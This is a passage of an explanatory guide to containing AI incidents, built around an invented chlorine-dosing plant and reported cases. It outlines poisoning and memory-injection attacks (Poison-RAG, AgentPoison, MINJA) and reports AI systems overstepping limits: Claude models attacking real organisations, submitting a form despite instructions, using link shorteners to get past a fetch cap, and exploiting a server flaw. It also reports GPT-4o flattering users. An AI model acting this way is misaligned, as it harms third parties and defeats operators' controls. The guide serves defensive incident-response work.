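# Containing AI Incidents Without Disabling Human-Operated Safety Controls

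## AI incidents, AI components and what containment means

Containing an AI incident means limiting the harm from a misbehaving AI system, even before anyone has found or repaired the cause. The operator can suspend the instructions the system runs on, block the documents it draws from, pause or reverse a recent change, remove its ability to act, or switch it off entirely. These actions differ in how fast they work, how much harm they stop and how much useful work they interrupt. Where an AI system is involved in a physical process, such as a water supply or a moving vehicle, containment must also leave people able to see, steer and stop the process once the AI is off.

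Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, and some of it fits AI badly.

### One request and the parts it passes through

An AI assistant is made of several parts, though a user sees it as one. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary practices from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, says that an AI agent typically consists of at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) An AI component is any part that an operator can change separately.

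In an invented example, a small town's water-treatment plant doses its water with chlorine to kill microbes. Too little or too much chlorine makes the water unsafe. The plant has an AI assistant that fetches passages from equipment manuals, follows a system prompt and can change the chlorine dosing rate. The operators also have three controls that work without the assistant: a manual panel for the dosing pump, alarms on the chlorine level, and an independent dosing trip, which stops the pump when its own sensor detects too much chlorine, regardless of the assistant's commands. These are critical non-AI controls, which let people monitor, steer or stop a process without the AI and whose loss could cause serious harm.

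| Component | At the invented plant | A fault that could enter there |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | The text box on a control-room computer | An operator types the wrong unit |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the plant gives the model ahead of any operator's message | An edit drops the line about asking before a dose change |
| Retrieval source | The store of manuals that the software searches before the model answers | An outdated or planted page turns up in the search |
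| Model | The trained network that turns all this text into an answer or a command | A supplier's update makes it worse at reading tables |
| Configuration | Versioned settings that fix the model version, filters, thresholds and permissions | A new version raises the largest dose change allowed |
| Tool | The function that passes a new dosing rate to the pump's controller | A coding error sends a command twice |
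| Credential | The digital key that the controller accepts from the assistant | A thief copies the key |

Suppose overnight rain has muddied the river, and an operator types a request to adjust the chlorine. The interface passes on the text with the operator's identity. The scaffolding looks up the configuration, puts the system prompt before the message, searches the manuals and adds the best-matching passage. The model receives all of this as one text and outputs a command to run the pump at a certain rate. The scaffolding checks the command against the permissions, attaches the credential and sends it through the tool to the controller. The controller is part of the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The pump speeds up, and the screen shows the change.

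Suppose the plant switched last year from a 6% chlorine solution to a 12% one, and nobody removed the old manual. The search returns the old page, the model takes the pump rate from it, and the water gets twice the chlorine it should.

Operators can cut that chain at any hand-over. If they withdraw the dosing tool, the assistant can't send any command through it, good or bad, whichever upstream part produced the command. If they block the old manual, the assistant stays useful, but the problem stops only if the manual was causing it. To identify the cause, they need a record of each step. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists what to log: who asked, the prompt, the documents retrieved, the model version, the tool calls, the output, and an identifier that links these records across services.

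### Attack, error or fault

The event in that story is an AI incident, even though nobody attacked the plant and no part of the assistant broke. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or is about to, whether through attack, error or fault. In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, uses a similarly broad definition. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) counts any event in which undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, with or without intent.

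The older definition of an incident is narrower. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from a US statute, under which an incident either endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or violates law or security policy. An honest mix-up over manuals doesn't clearly fit that wording. The broader definition matters because incidents without an attacker are more common, at least in the older record. In-Q-Tel and its partner BNH.AI reviewed 169 AI incidents in 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker, so a plan written only for attacks would have missed nearly all of them. The sample is a poor guide to today's proportions because it consists of press reports from 1988 to 2021. It predates most assistants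 that can act through tools, and it leaves out any break-in that the victim kept quiet.

US officials are now trying to classify AI incidents. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose one category for attacks on an AI system and another for harm from its misuse or malfunction, which includes operational failures in critical infrastructure. NIST, NSA and CISA add the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action an attacker induces through planted text counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident.

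At the plant, the same overdose could fall into any of these categories. If the old page was left in the store by accident, it is a malfunction. If an outsider put it there, it is an attack. If the assistant found a way round its dosing limit without any prompting, it is a control incident. The pump runs at the same speed in all three cases, and the operator at the panel cannot tell them apart. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) similarly notes that responders often first detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and link it to the AI only after analysing its cause.

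### Where containment sits in the sequence

Incident responders prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover and review. The standard wording comes from Special Publication 800-61 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and people often confuse two versions of it. Revision 2, the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* of August 2012, has a cycle of four phases, the third of which combines containment, eradication and recovery. Revision 3, by Nelson and colleagues (April 2025), instead follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and keeps the four phases only in a table that maps them to the new scheme. The Japan AI Safety Institute, for example, attributes the four phases to revision 3.

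| Step | Phase in revision 2 (2012) | Function in revision 3 (2025) | At the invented plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Managers decide who may cut the assistant off from the pump |
| Detection | Detection and analysis | Detect | A chlorine alarm sounds |
| Containment | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond | Operators stop the assistant from changing the dose |
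| Eradication | Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond | Engineers remove the old manual |
| Recovery | Containment, eradication and recovery | Recover | The assistant returns to work under closer watch |
| Review | Post-incident activity | Identify (its "Improvement" category) | Staff work out why the manual was still there |

Nelson and colleagues dropped the cycle because incidents now happen often and recovery can take weeks or months, so organisations cannot wait until the end to act on the lessons. In 2012, incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues let each organisation use whichever model suits it. The old steps are still useful for AI incidents, and the Coalition for Secure AI's summary plan goes further than revision 2 by separating containment from eradication and recovery as its own phase.

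Both revisions cover only cybersecurity. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update to the guidance among its plans. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Part B would cover the hypothetical overdose.

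### What containment is, and what it is not

Nelson and colleagues define containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". Applied to AI, this means limiting the harm of an incident before anyone has identified or repaired its cause. According to NIST's 2012 guide, containment gives teams time to develop a suitable remedy. The guide's examples are blunt: shutting down a system, disconnecting it, or disabling certain functions. It advises teams to decide in advance how long a measure may last, from an emergency workaround removed after four hours to a permanent solution.

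Prevention happens before there is an incident to contain. If the plant had cleared out its old manuals when it changed solutions, it would have had nothing to contain. Repair, which the security guides call eradication, removes the cause, and recovery restores the service. Sometimes an action's purpose is all that determines which category it belongs to. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework lists rollback, the return to an earlier version of a component that people believe to be safe, as both containment and eradication, which seems right. A plant is containing the incident if it returns to last month's model because something is wrong now and there were no apparent problems last month. If it returns to that model because tests have shown the new one to be at fault, it is making a repair.

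"Containment" has another meaning in AI safety, where containing a model means confining it in a sandbox, a closed environment that should prevent it from reaching anything outside. This is a standing precaution, in place whether or not anything has gone wrong. Both meanings can appear in one document. NIST, NSA and CISA put shutting down undesired activity under "respond", then under "recover" advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. In the second case, the word appears to mean the barriers around the agent. Security teams also sometimes steer a human attacker into a sandbox to watch what they do. NIST called this a form of containment in 2012, but Nelson and colleagues now warn that it delays containment.

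Containment also doesn't reverse changes the AI has already made. If the operators cut the assistant off after it has doubled the dose, the pump keeps running at the doubled rate until someone turns it down or the trip stops it. Cutting a system off can even cause further damage. NIST's guide describes a malicious program that regularly checks whether the computer it has compromised can reach another machine. When a responder unplugs the network cable, the check fails and the program wipes or encrypts the disk.

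### Acting before the cause is known

Brennen writes that AI systems are so complicated that it can take weeks to understand why something went wrong. In-Q-Tel therefore wants every AI system to have a Short-Term Containment Plan before deployment, which describes what to do with the system during those weeks. The figure is a practitioner's estimate, but AI failures are harder to diagnose than ordinary software failures. In ordinary software, the same input generally causes the same failure, so an engineer can replay it, find the faulty line and test the patch. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that this method can fail for AI because a model's output is partly random, so the same request may work tomorrow. Bad behaviour can also come from a combination of training data, retrieved text and the user's context, with no single defect to find.

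Microsoft's rule, published on its security blog, is "Containment before investigation", with the investigation running alongside. The company stops the active harm within the first hour, widens the measures to related cases over the next day, and fixes the source over the following days or weeks. It considers a team ready if the team can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. That standard developed around harmful text and images. An hour looks far too long for a chlorine pump, because the overdosed water may have left the plant by then.

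Two objections to acting first have some merit. NIST's 2012 guide holds that responders need an accurate cause to contain an incident fully, so what they do in the first minutes may contain it only partly. Acting can also destroy evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, because a model will not generally give the same output twice and a lost record may be impossible to recreate. But operators can hardly wait for copies while chlorine is going into the mains. The plant can address both objections by keeping logs continuously, so that stopping the assistant destroys little evidence, and by treating the first containment step as provisional.

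A team can settle much of this before an incident, and NIST found such decisions "much easier to make" when strategies are fixed beforehand. Brennen's list for an incident policy includes who decides, how staff reproduce and verify a fault, and when to watch a misbehaving system instead of stopping it. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, calls for a containment decision tree based on what can be isolated without breaking production and what harm could result from doing nothing. A usable plan for the plant would name the operator on shift who may withdraw the dosing tool, include instructions for doing so, and assign someone to set the rate by hand at the manual panel.

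A plan like that also guards against stopping more than necessary. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts AI systems by whether people can observe them and whether people can control them. It expects excessive countermeasures when people can control a system but can't observe it, because they can't find the faulty part and so stop everything. It is just as easy to stop too little. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in NIST's workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that reaches many tools and connected services. At the plant, unplugging the control-room computer closes the chat window, but the scaffolding runs on a server elsewhere, still holds the credential, and can still send commands to the pump.

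## Suspending prompts, blocking retrieval sources and pausing configurations

Operators can also intervene before the model produces a command, by changing its instructions, the documents that the software fetches for it, the settings that connect the parts, or the model itself. These changes are attractive first steps because they leave much of the assistant running, but they give less protection than they seem to. A better prompt or a cleaner set of manuals only makes a bad command less likely, whereas withdrawing the water plant's dosing tool blocks it.

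### Prompts

Many assistants use a separate prompt template for each task. A template is a fixed text with gaps that the software fills in. The plant's assistant might have one template for dose changes and another for summarising shift logs. An operator can suspend the dosing template by marking it inactive. The scaffolding then answers dose requests with a fixed refusal instead of passing them to the model, and log summaries continue as normal. This stops any fault confined to that task, whether it comes from the template's wording, the documents or the model. Suspension fails if people can reach the same function another way. For example, if the log template can also call the dosing tool, an operator who types a dose request there may still get a dose change.

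A template's effects can also remain in the model after the template is suspended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often from GPT-5.1 onwards. One optional template, the "Nerdy" personality, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and the mentions became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model then in use. But they became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy template. During training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors written under that template, and the habit had spread to answers written without it.

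OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of the creatures. It also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want them back. An instruction like this is quick to add, but the model keeps the habit, which can return whenever the instruction is absent.

If the trouble began with an edit to the prompt, the operator can restore the last version that ran before it and restart open conversations, some of which may still carry the newer text. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Code, its coding agent, in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the prompt on 16 April that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and normally 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal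 testing had shown no harm. While investigating user complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic removed the line in a software release on 20 April, so an installation that had not updated would presumably have kept it.

Restoring an earlier version of a prompt discards any good edits made since. The older text may also work poorly with a newer model, because each model responds to instructions a little differently. Restoring the prompt also doesn't block instructions that reach the model by another route.

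### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed its prompt to direct it towards a specific answer on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The bot began to make statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised and started to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can review them. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February. Whatever the company did after February, it had not stopped someone from making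 another such edit.

xAI contained Grok's July incident by disabling the bot on X, and repaired its instructions afterwards. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI noticed bad responses on the morning of 8 July but didn't disable the bot until mid-afternoon, when the update had been live for 16 hours. It then removed the old code and restructured the system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* also reports that xAI took Grok offline before identifying the faulty instructions.

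The source of those instructions is not entirely clear. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had edited the public prompt over the 4 July weekend, adding a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims. That line, which anyone could have read on GitHub, may have been the cause. But xAI maintains that old code supplied the instructions, in which case a person who checked only the published file could have missed them. Operators can settle this kind of question by logging the complete text that reaches the model after the scaffolding has assembled it, since the prompt file shows only what somebody meant to send.

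By 15 July xAI had changed the prompt again. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering when people asked what it "thought" about a topic. xAI said the model had inferred that it should align with the company or its owner. Because the model had made this inference itself, restoring an older prompt was not an obvious remedy, and xAI wrote new instructions instead.

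### Filtering known bad inputs

A filter checks each message before it reaches the model, using either a list of forbidden phrases or patterns or a smaller model trained to recognise them. It rejects any message that matches. This works well when many people send the same message, but badly when someone rewords the request.

In January 2026, Google removed some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results. A Guardian investigation had found that summaries about liver tests could lead people with serious liver disease to think they were healthy, according to Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. The removal covered the exact searches the newspaper had reported, but variations such as "lft reference range" still produced summaries at first. TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026)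 reports that TechCrunch found no summaries for those variations several hours after the story appeared. Google does not comment on individual removals, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, so it is unknown whether the company widened the block or made some other change.

Attackers deliberately reword prompts to get past filters. Microsoft treats allow-and-block lists as a tool for the first hours and calls them "a losing proposition as a permanent solution". The Coalition for Secure AI describes a research attack, AgentPoison, whose trigger phrases read naturally enough to pass filters and still worked after rewording. Filters also block legitimate messages. A rule that blocks messages about doubling the chlorine would block an operator asking why the chlorine has doubled. In the invented overdose, filtering messages would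 not have helped, because the operator's request was ordinary and the wrong number came from a manual.

### Retrieval sources

To act on a retrieval source, an operator needs to know that the model receives passages from an index, not the original file. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages, usually converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and stores the passages and embeddings in the index. When a question arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model.

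The broadest action is to block a source by removing a whole document store or website from the list that the software searches. This prevents retrieval of every bad passage in the source, including ones that nobody has found. The assistant may then answer from what the model learned in training, without any indication that it is doing so. At the plant, an assistant that has lost all its manuals might guess a pump rate. It is safer to also have the scaffolding decline the request when the search returns nothing.

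Quarantine is narrower because it removes only the suspect item. In the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for poisoned retrieval data, the team temporarily takes the item out of the index, alerts the people who maintain the data, has them review the item, and then rebuilds the index from items that have passed review. The playbook responds to Poison-RAG, an attack that changes only a document's tags. The text of such a document will look normal to a reviewer, so the tags need checking as well. The same research found it easier to hide a popular item than to promote an obscure one, and quarantine can't restore a good item that has been hidden. If bad tags have hidden the plant's current manual, removing the old manual leaves the assistant with neither.

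Returning to an earlier index helps when the team knows roughly when the trouble began but not which document caused it. The operator points the software at a saved copy of the index from before that date. This removes everything added since, including corrections, and restores everything deleted. That could cause a problem at the plant, where an index from before the switch to 12% chlorine would contain the old dosing page and no newer one.

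In May 2024 Google limited its sources without blocking them. AI Overviews had just become available to everyone in the United States, and users were sharing its advice to eat rocks and to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google's *AI Overviews* traces the advice about rocks to satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the advice about glue to discussion forums. Within about two weeks of the launch, Google had limited the use of satire and humour, restricted user-generated content in answers that could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search. It did not ban forums, which it considers a good source of first-hand information. Errors from other causes remained possible. Google acknowledged, for example, that the system sometimes misread the language of a good page.

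A block can also fail without anyone noticing. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions from a company's own emails and files, and administrators can set a policy that blocks it from using items with certain confidentiality labels. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error defeated the policy in two folders, Sent Items and Drafts. An administrator who had tested the policy with a labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February. Windows Central's *Microsoft 365 Copilot AI summarizing confidential emails* reports that a fix began to roll out around then. In a statement printed in The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft later said that it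 had deployed a configuration update to enterprise customers worldwide. It also said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, which makes the harm smaller than the headlines suggested.

### Where a deleted page survives

If the plant's operators delete the old manual from the shared drive, the assistant will still find its passages in the index until someone removes them there or the software rebuilds the index. Other copies are harder to deal with than the one in the index.

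Operators also need to clear any cache of finished answers. Some systems store these and return them when the same question comes up again, so the old pump rate can reappear without a new search. A prompt cache is less of a worry. It lets the model reuse its recent processing of text at the start of a request, but only when the new request contains the same text, so it cannot restore a deleted page to a request that no longer includes it. Anthropic describes Claude Code's prompt cache as emptying itself after a period of inactivity.

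The copy in the conversation itself is harder to remove. The software normally resends the earlier part of a chat with every new message, so a passage the model read at nine o'clock is still in its input at noon. In Claude Code, the model's earlier reasoning also stays in the history, so a conclusion it drew from a page can remain after the page is removed.

Some agents also keep memory between conversations, sometimes shared among users. The Coalition for Secure AI describes an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user gets an agent to save false reasoning that it later retrieves for someone else. In one test, a medical agent picked up fabricated treatment reasoning tied to a patient's identifier. Blocking the attacker's account afterwards does not delete the saved record.

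Summaries are the hardest to trace. If the assistant wrote last night's handover note and put the old pump rate in it, the note won't show which manual the figure came from. Someone may then save the note to the shared drive, where the software indexes it as a new document. The practical defence is to record which documents the assistant had in its context each time it wrote or saved something. Without that record, operators can only discard everything written since the bad page first appeared.

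Clearing an agent's memory can disrupt its work. Anthropic saw a similar problem after it shipped a change on 26 March 2026 that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lacked any record of why it had chosen its actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. An agent that loses its history halfway through a job may repeat part of it. For example, a dosing assistant with no record of raising the chlorine could raise it again. Operators should therefore stop the job before they clear the memory.

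### Configurations

The mildest action on a configuration is to freeze it. From the moment of the freeze, nobody releases any change except those meant to contain the incident. A freeze doesn't stop the current fault, but it keeps the evidence readable. Anthropic had three separate problems in Claude Code that spring, each affecting different users over different dates:

| Change to Claude Code | Live from | Reversed or fixed | Days |
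|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that repeatedly cleared earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Together, the problems looked like a general, patchy decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it could not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most sessions. If the company had frozen changes when the complaints began, it would not have added the second and third problems to the first. But this is easier to see in hindsight, and a company can hardly halt all its releases whenever some users are unhappy. A freeze also delays security patches, so someone needs the authority to grant exceptions.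 It also has to cover changes that arrive automatically, such as a supplier's model update.

An operator can pause one configuration when several run side by side, such as when a company tries a new version on some of its users. The operator redirects all requests from the suspect version to another. This stops faults that depend on the suspect version's particular combination of parts, even if each part works properly alone. It does not stop faults in anything the versions share, such as an index. The remaining version also needs enough capacity for the extra requests.

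If only one configuration is running, the operator can restore the last known good one. "Known good" usually means only that nobody complained about it. Old settings can also specify a model that the supplier has since withdrawn, or bring back permissions that someone removed for a reason. At the plant, last month's configuration might restore the lower limit on dose changes along with the access of an employee who has left. Operators should compare the two versions line by line first, or restore only the settings in question if time allows.

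### Rolling back or replacing the model

To roll back a model, engineers make the earlier version available again and gradually shift requests to it, watching for errors, until the newer version receives none. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence for the best-documented case, the rollback of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. An update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

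OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The update was fully live for three days before the rollback began, and the company spent most of that time establishing that there was a problem.

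The rollback worked even though OpenAI had not established the cause of the sycophancy. Its early assessment was that several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the problem. Returning to the old version removed all of these changes, good and bad. It could not take back advice that people had already received from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It also did not fix the training process, which the company planned to change afterwards.

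Rolling back a model does not fix a fault that lies outside it. The prompt line that limited Claude Code's answers lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, so switching back to the older model would not have avoided the drop. An operator who rents a model can also roll back only if the supplier keeps the earlier version available.

If there is no earlier version to return to, operators can route requests to a different model. This avoids faults specific to the first model but introduces those of the second, which will also be running a prompt written for the first. Models differ even within one family, which is why Anthropic adjusts its software before each release. Operators should not connect a replacement to the pump until someone has tried it with the plant's own prompt and tools.

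### Matching the action to the architecture

The Coalition for Secure AI lists containment measures that apply to any system, namely emergency prompt filters, request rate limits, isolating a component, and blocking users or network addresses. It then adds measures for each architecture. The last column below gives the main things those added measures can leave behind.

| Architecture | Measures that the Coalition for Secure AI lists | What can remain |
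|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Validate inputs, reduce the temperature, filter content | Wrong answers to ordinary questions |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Notes and documents saved elsewhere |
| Model with retrieval | Quarantine data sources, validate search results | Passages in open conversations and caches |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check for excess permissions | Changes the agent has already made |
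| Agent with retrieval | Combine the measures above and secure the interfaces | Changes already made, and copies outside the system |

The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Lowering it makes answers more repeatable but not more accurate. With the old manual still in the index, a lower temperature would make the model give the plant the same wrong rate more consistently.

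The list is a starting point, because where the bad text came from matters as much as the architecture. The Coalition's playbook for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads, bases the response on the source of those instructions. If the instructions came from a user, the team suspends that user's session. If they came from a retrieved page, it filters the page or lowers its ranking. If they are in the agent's own configuration, it takes the whole agent offline.

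Before any of these steps, the Coalition wants forensic copies that include the state of the index and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It also wants a record of every containment action. Operators who rent a model can't copy its weights, so they will have to note the exact version instead. Because storage is limited, the framework recommends deciding at the design stage what to keep.

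Its own playbooks don't quite follow the rule. The poisoned-tag playbook starts by quarantining the item and has no step for making a copy before rebuilding the index. The MINJA playbook isolates the session before sending analysts a snapshot of the memory. Blocking first is less careless than it may seem, because it leaves the record intact, unlike purging a conversation or resetting a memory. A workable order is to block access immediately, then make a copy, and delete last.

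### Remediation in stages, and what a passing test proves

Microsoft's three stages order these actions by time. Input blocks, filters and access limits belong to the first hour. The next day's wider measures may cover thousands of related cases, and Microsoft considers automation essential because people can't review that many by hand. The slower repairs change the safety classifiers (the programs that flag harmful content), the model or the wider system. Microsoft advises giving each stage an owner and written conditions for starting and ending it. OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update followed a similar order, with a prompt change overnight, a rollback the next day and changes to training later.

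The weak point of any such plan is deciding that a stage has worked. Each action needs its own check, and a way back.

| Action | How to confirm it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a template | Try the task in several wordings and through the other templates | Reactivate it for a few users first |
| Restore an earlier prompt | Log the full text that reaches the model from each server | Reapply the later edits one at a time |
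| Filter inputs | Send the blocked message, rewordings of it and ordinary requests | Delete the rule, or give it an expiry date from the start |
| Block a source or document | Search the index for a distinctive phrase, from old and new conversations | Readmit documents after review |
| Return to an earlier index | Compare its contents with a list of current documents | Add the newer documents back in batches |
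| Freeze changes | Compare running versions with a record from the start of the freeze | Release the waiting changes one by one |
| Pause or restore a configuration | Check which version each server has loaded | Send the newer version a small share of requests |
| Roll back or replace a model | Check the version recorded with each answer | Shift requests back in steps |

These checks show that the action took effect. It is harder to show that the bad behaviour has stopped, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Suppose the plant's assistant still gets 2 in every 100 dose requests wrong. A single test will pass 98% of the time, and fifty tests will all pass with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Engineers would need to run 149 tests to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests all pass, the true failure rate could still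 be as high as about 3/*n*, so a team would need some 30,000 clean tests to show that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

That arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use, and often they don't. The bug that cleared Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a thousand tests in fresh sessions would all have passed. OpenAI's formal tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good because none of them measured sycophancy, and the users in a small trial liked the model. The only warning came from a few expert testers who felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

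Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after every stage, with sustained testing under varied conditions and an agreed end point. At the plant, the assistant could go back to suggesting doses while an operator calculates each one by hand and compares the two. The watch might end after 200 matching suggestions, including some from days when the river is muddy. By the rule of thumb, 200 matches would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%. At 30 requests a day, a 1.5% error rate would still mean about three wrong doses a week, so the independent dosing trip has to stay in service throughout.

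## Withdrawing tools and credentials, and switching the system off

An operator can keep a bad command from reaching the pump without knowing whether the prompt, a manual or the model is at fault. The narrowest way is to have a person approve each command, and the broadest is to switch the assistant off. These measures limit what the assistant can do regardless of what text the model produces, as long as something other than the model enforces them.

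### Instructions and enforced blocks

Instructing the model to "never change the dose without asking" only makes an unwanted dosing command less likely. A check in the scaffolding or the pump's controller acts on the command after the model issues it, so it rejects the command every time, even when planted text has overridden the instruction.

Anthropic encountered this difference several times in 2026. It had told Claude models in cybersecurity exercises that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that models attacked real organisations in four such incidents. In October the company disclosed milder cases, in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed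 Site Limits During Internal Tests*, one test asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The instruction depended on the model recognising the final click, which software that blocked every form submission would not have.

Enforced blocks have gaps too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. The company had capped the length of requests to prevent abuses such as injection attacks, which hide commands inside ordinary input. The shortened addresses fit within the cap, and the rule did not check where they led. A block is therefore most dependable close to whatever it protects. At the plant, that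 place is the pump's controller, because every dose change has to pass through it, whatever route the change took.

The table runs roughly from the narrowest action to the broadest.

| Action | What enforces it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for each action | The scaffolding holds each command until a person releases it | Wrong commands that a person approves |
| Make the system read-only | The receiving system rejects every change | Bad advice and leaks of data |
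| Disable one tool | The scaffolding rejects calls to that tool | The same action through another tool |
| Revoke a credential | The controller or a login service rejects the key | Access through other credentials |
| End a session | The program that runs the agent stops it | Other sessions, and jobs already handed over |
| Cut network access | A firewall drops traffic from the assistant's server | Work on the server itself |
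| Disable a feature | The application rejects every request for the feature | Other features that use the same tools |
| Shut the whole system down | The operating system or cloud service stops every process | Jobs queued elsewhere, and changes already made |

### Approval gates and read-only mode

With an approval gate, the scaffolding shows a person exactly what a command would do, such as "raise pump 1 from 2 to 3 litres an hour". If the person agrees, the scaffolding sends only that command. A line in the system prompt telling the model to get approval first is not a gate, because the model could get approval for one dose and then send a command for another.

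The approver needs an independent source to check commands against, such as a calculation based on the label on the chlorine tank. In the invented overdose, an operator who compared the command with the same outdated manual would have approved it. Approval also takes time. At a minute each, the plant's 30 dose requests a day would take an operator half an hour, but an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would need 33 hours of checking. People who face that many requests will probably start to approve them unread. For this reason, human review works better as a temporary measure, and the Coalition for Secure AI lists it among its temporary guardrails. For longer periods, operators can require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm.

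In read-only mode the assistant can look things up but not change them. The plant could give it an account that lets it read the chlorine level and the pump rate, and have the controller reject any other request from that account. The assistant could still give useful advice, but an operator who trusts a wrong figure could enter it by hand and cause the same overdose.

Read and write access are also harder to separate on the open web than at a pump. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, the model Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file requested, including the script's own code. According to Search Engine Journal, the model found a flaw in that code and used it to run commands on the server. Other people's machines may have such flaws, so an operator can't guarantee that a lookup tool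 won't affect them. On the open web, a short list of permitted sites offers better protection than a read-only label.

### Tools and credentials

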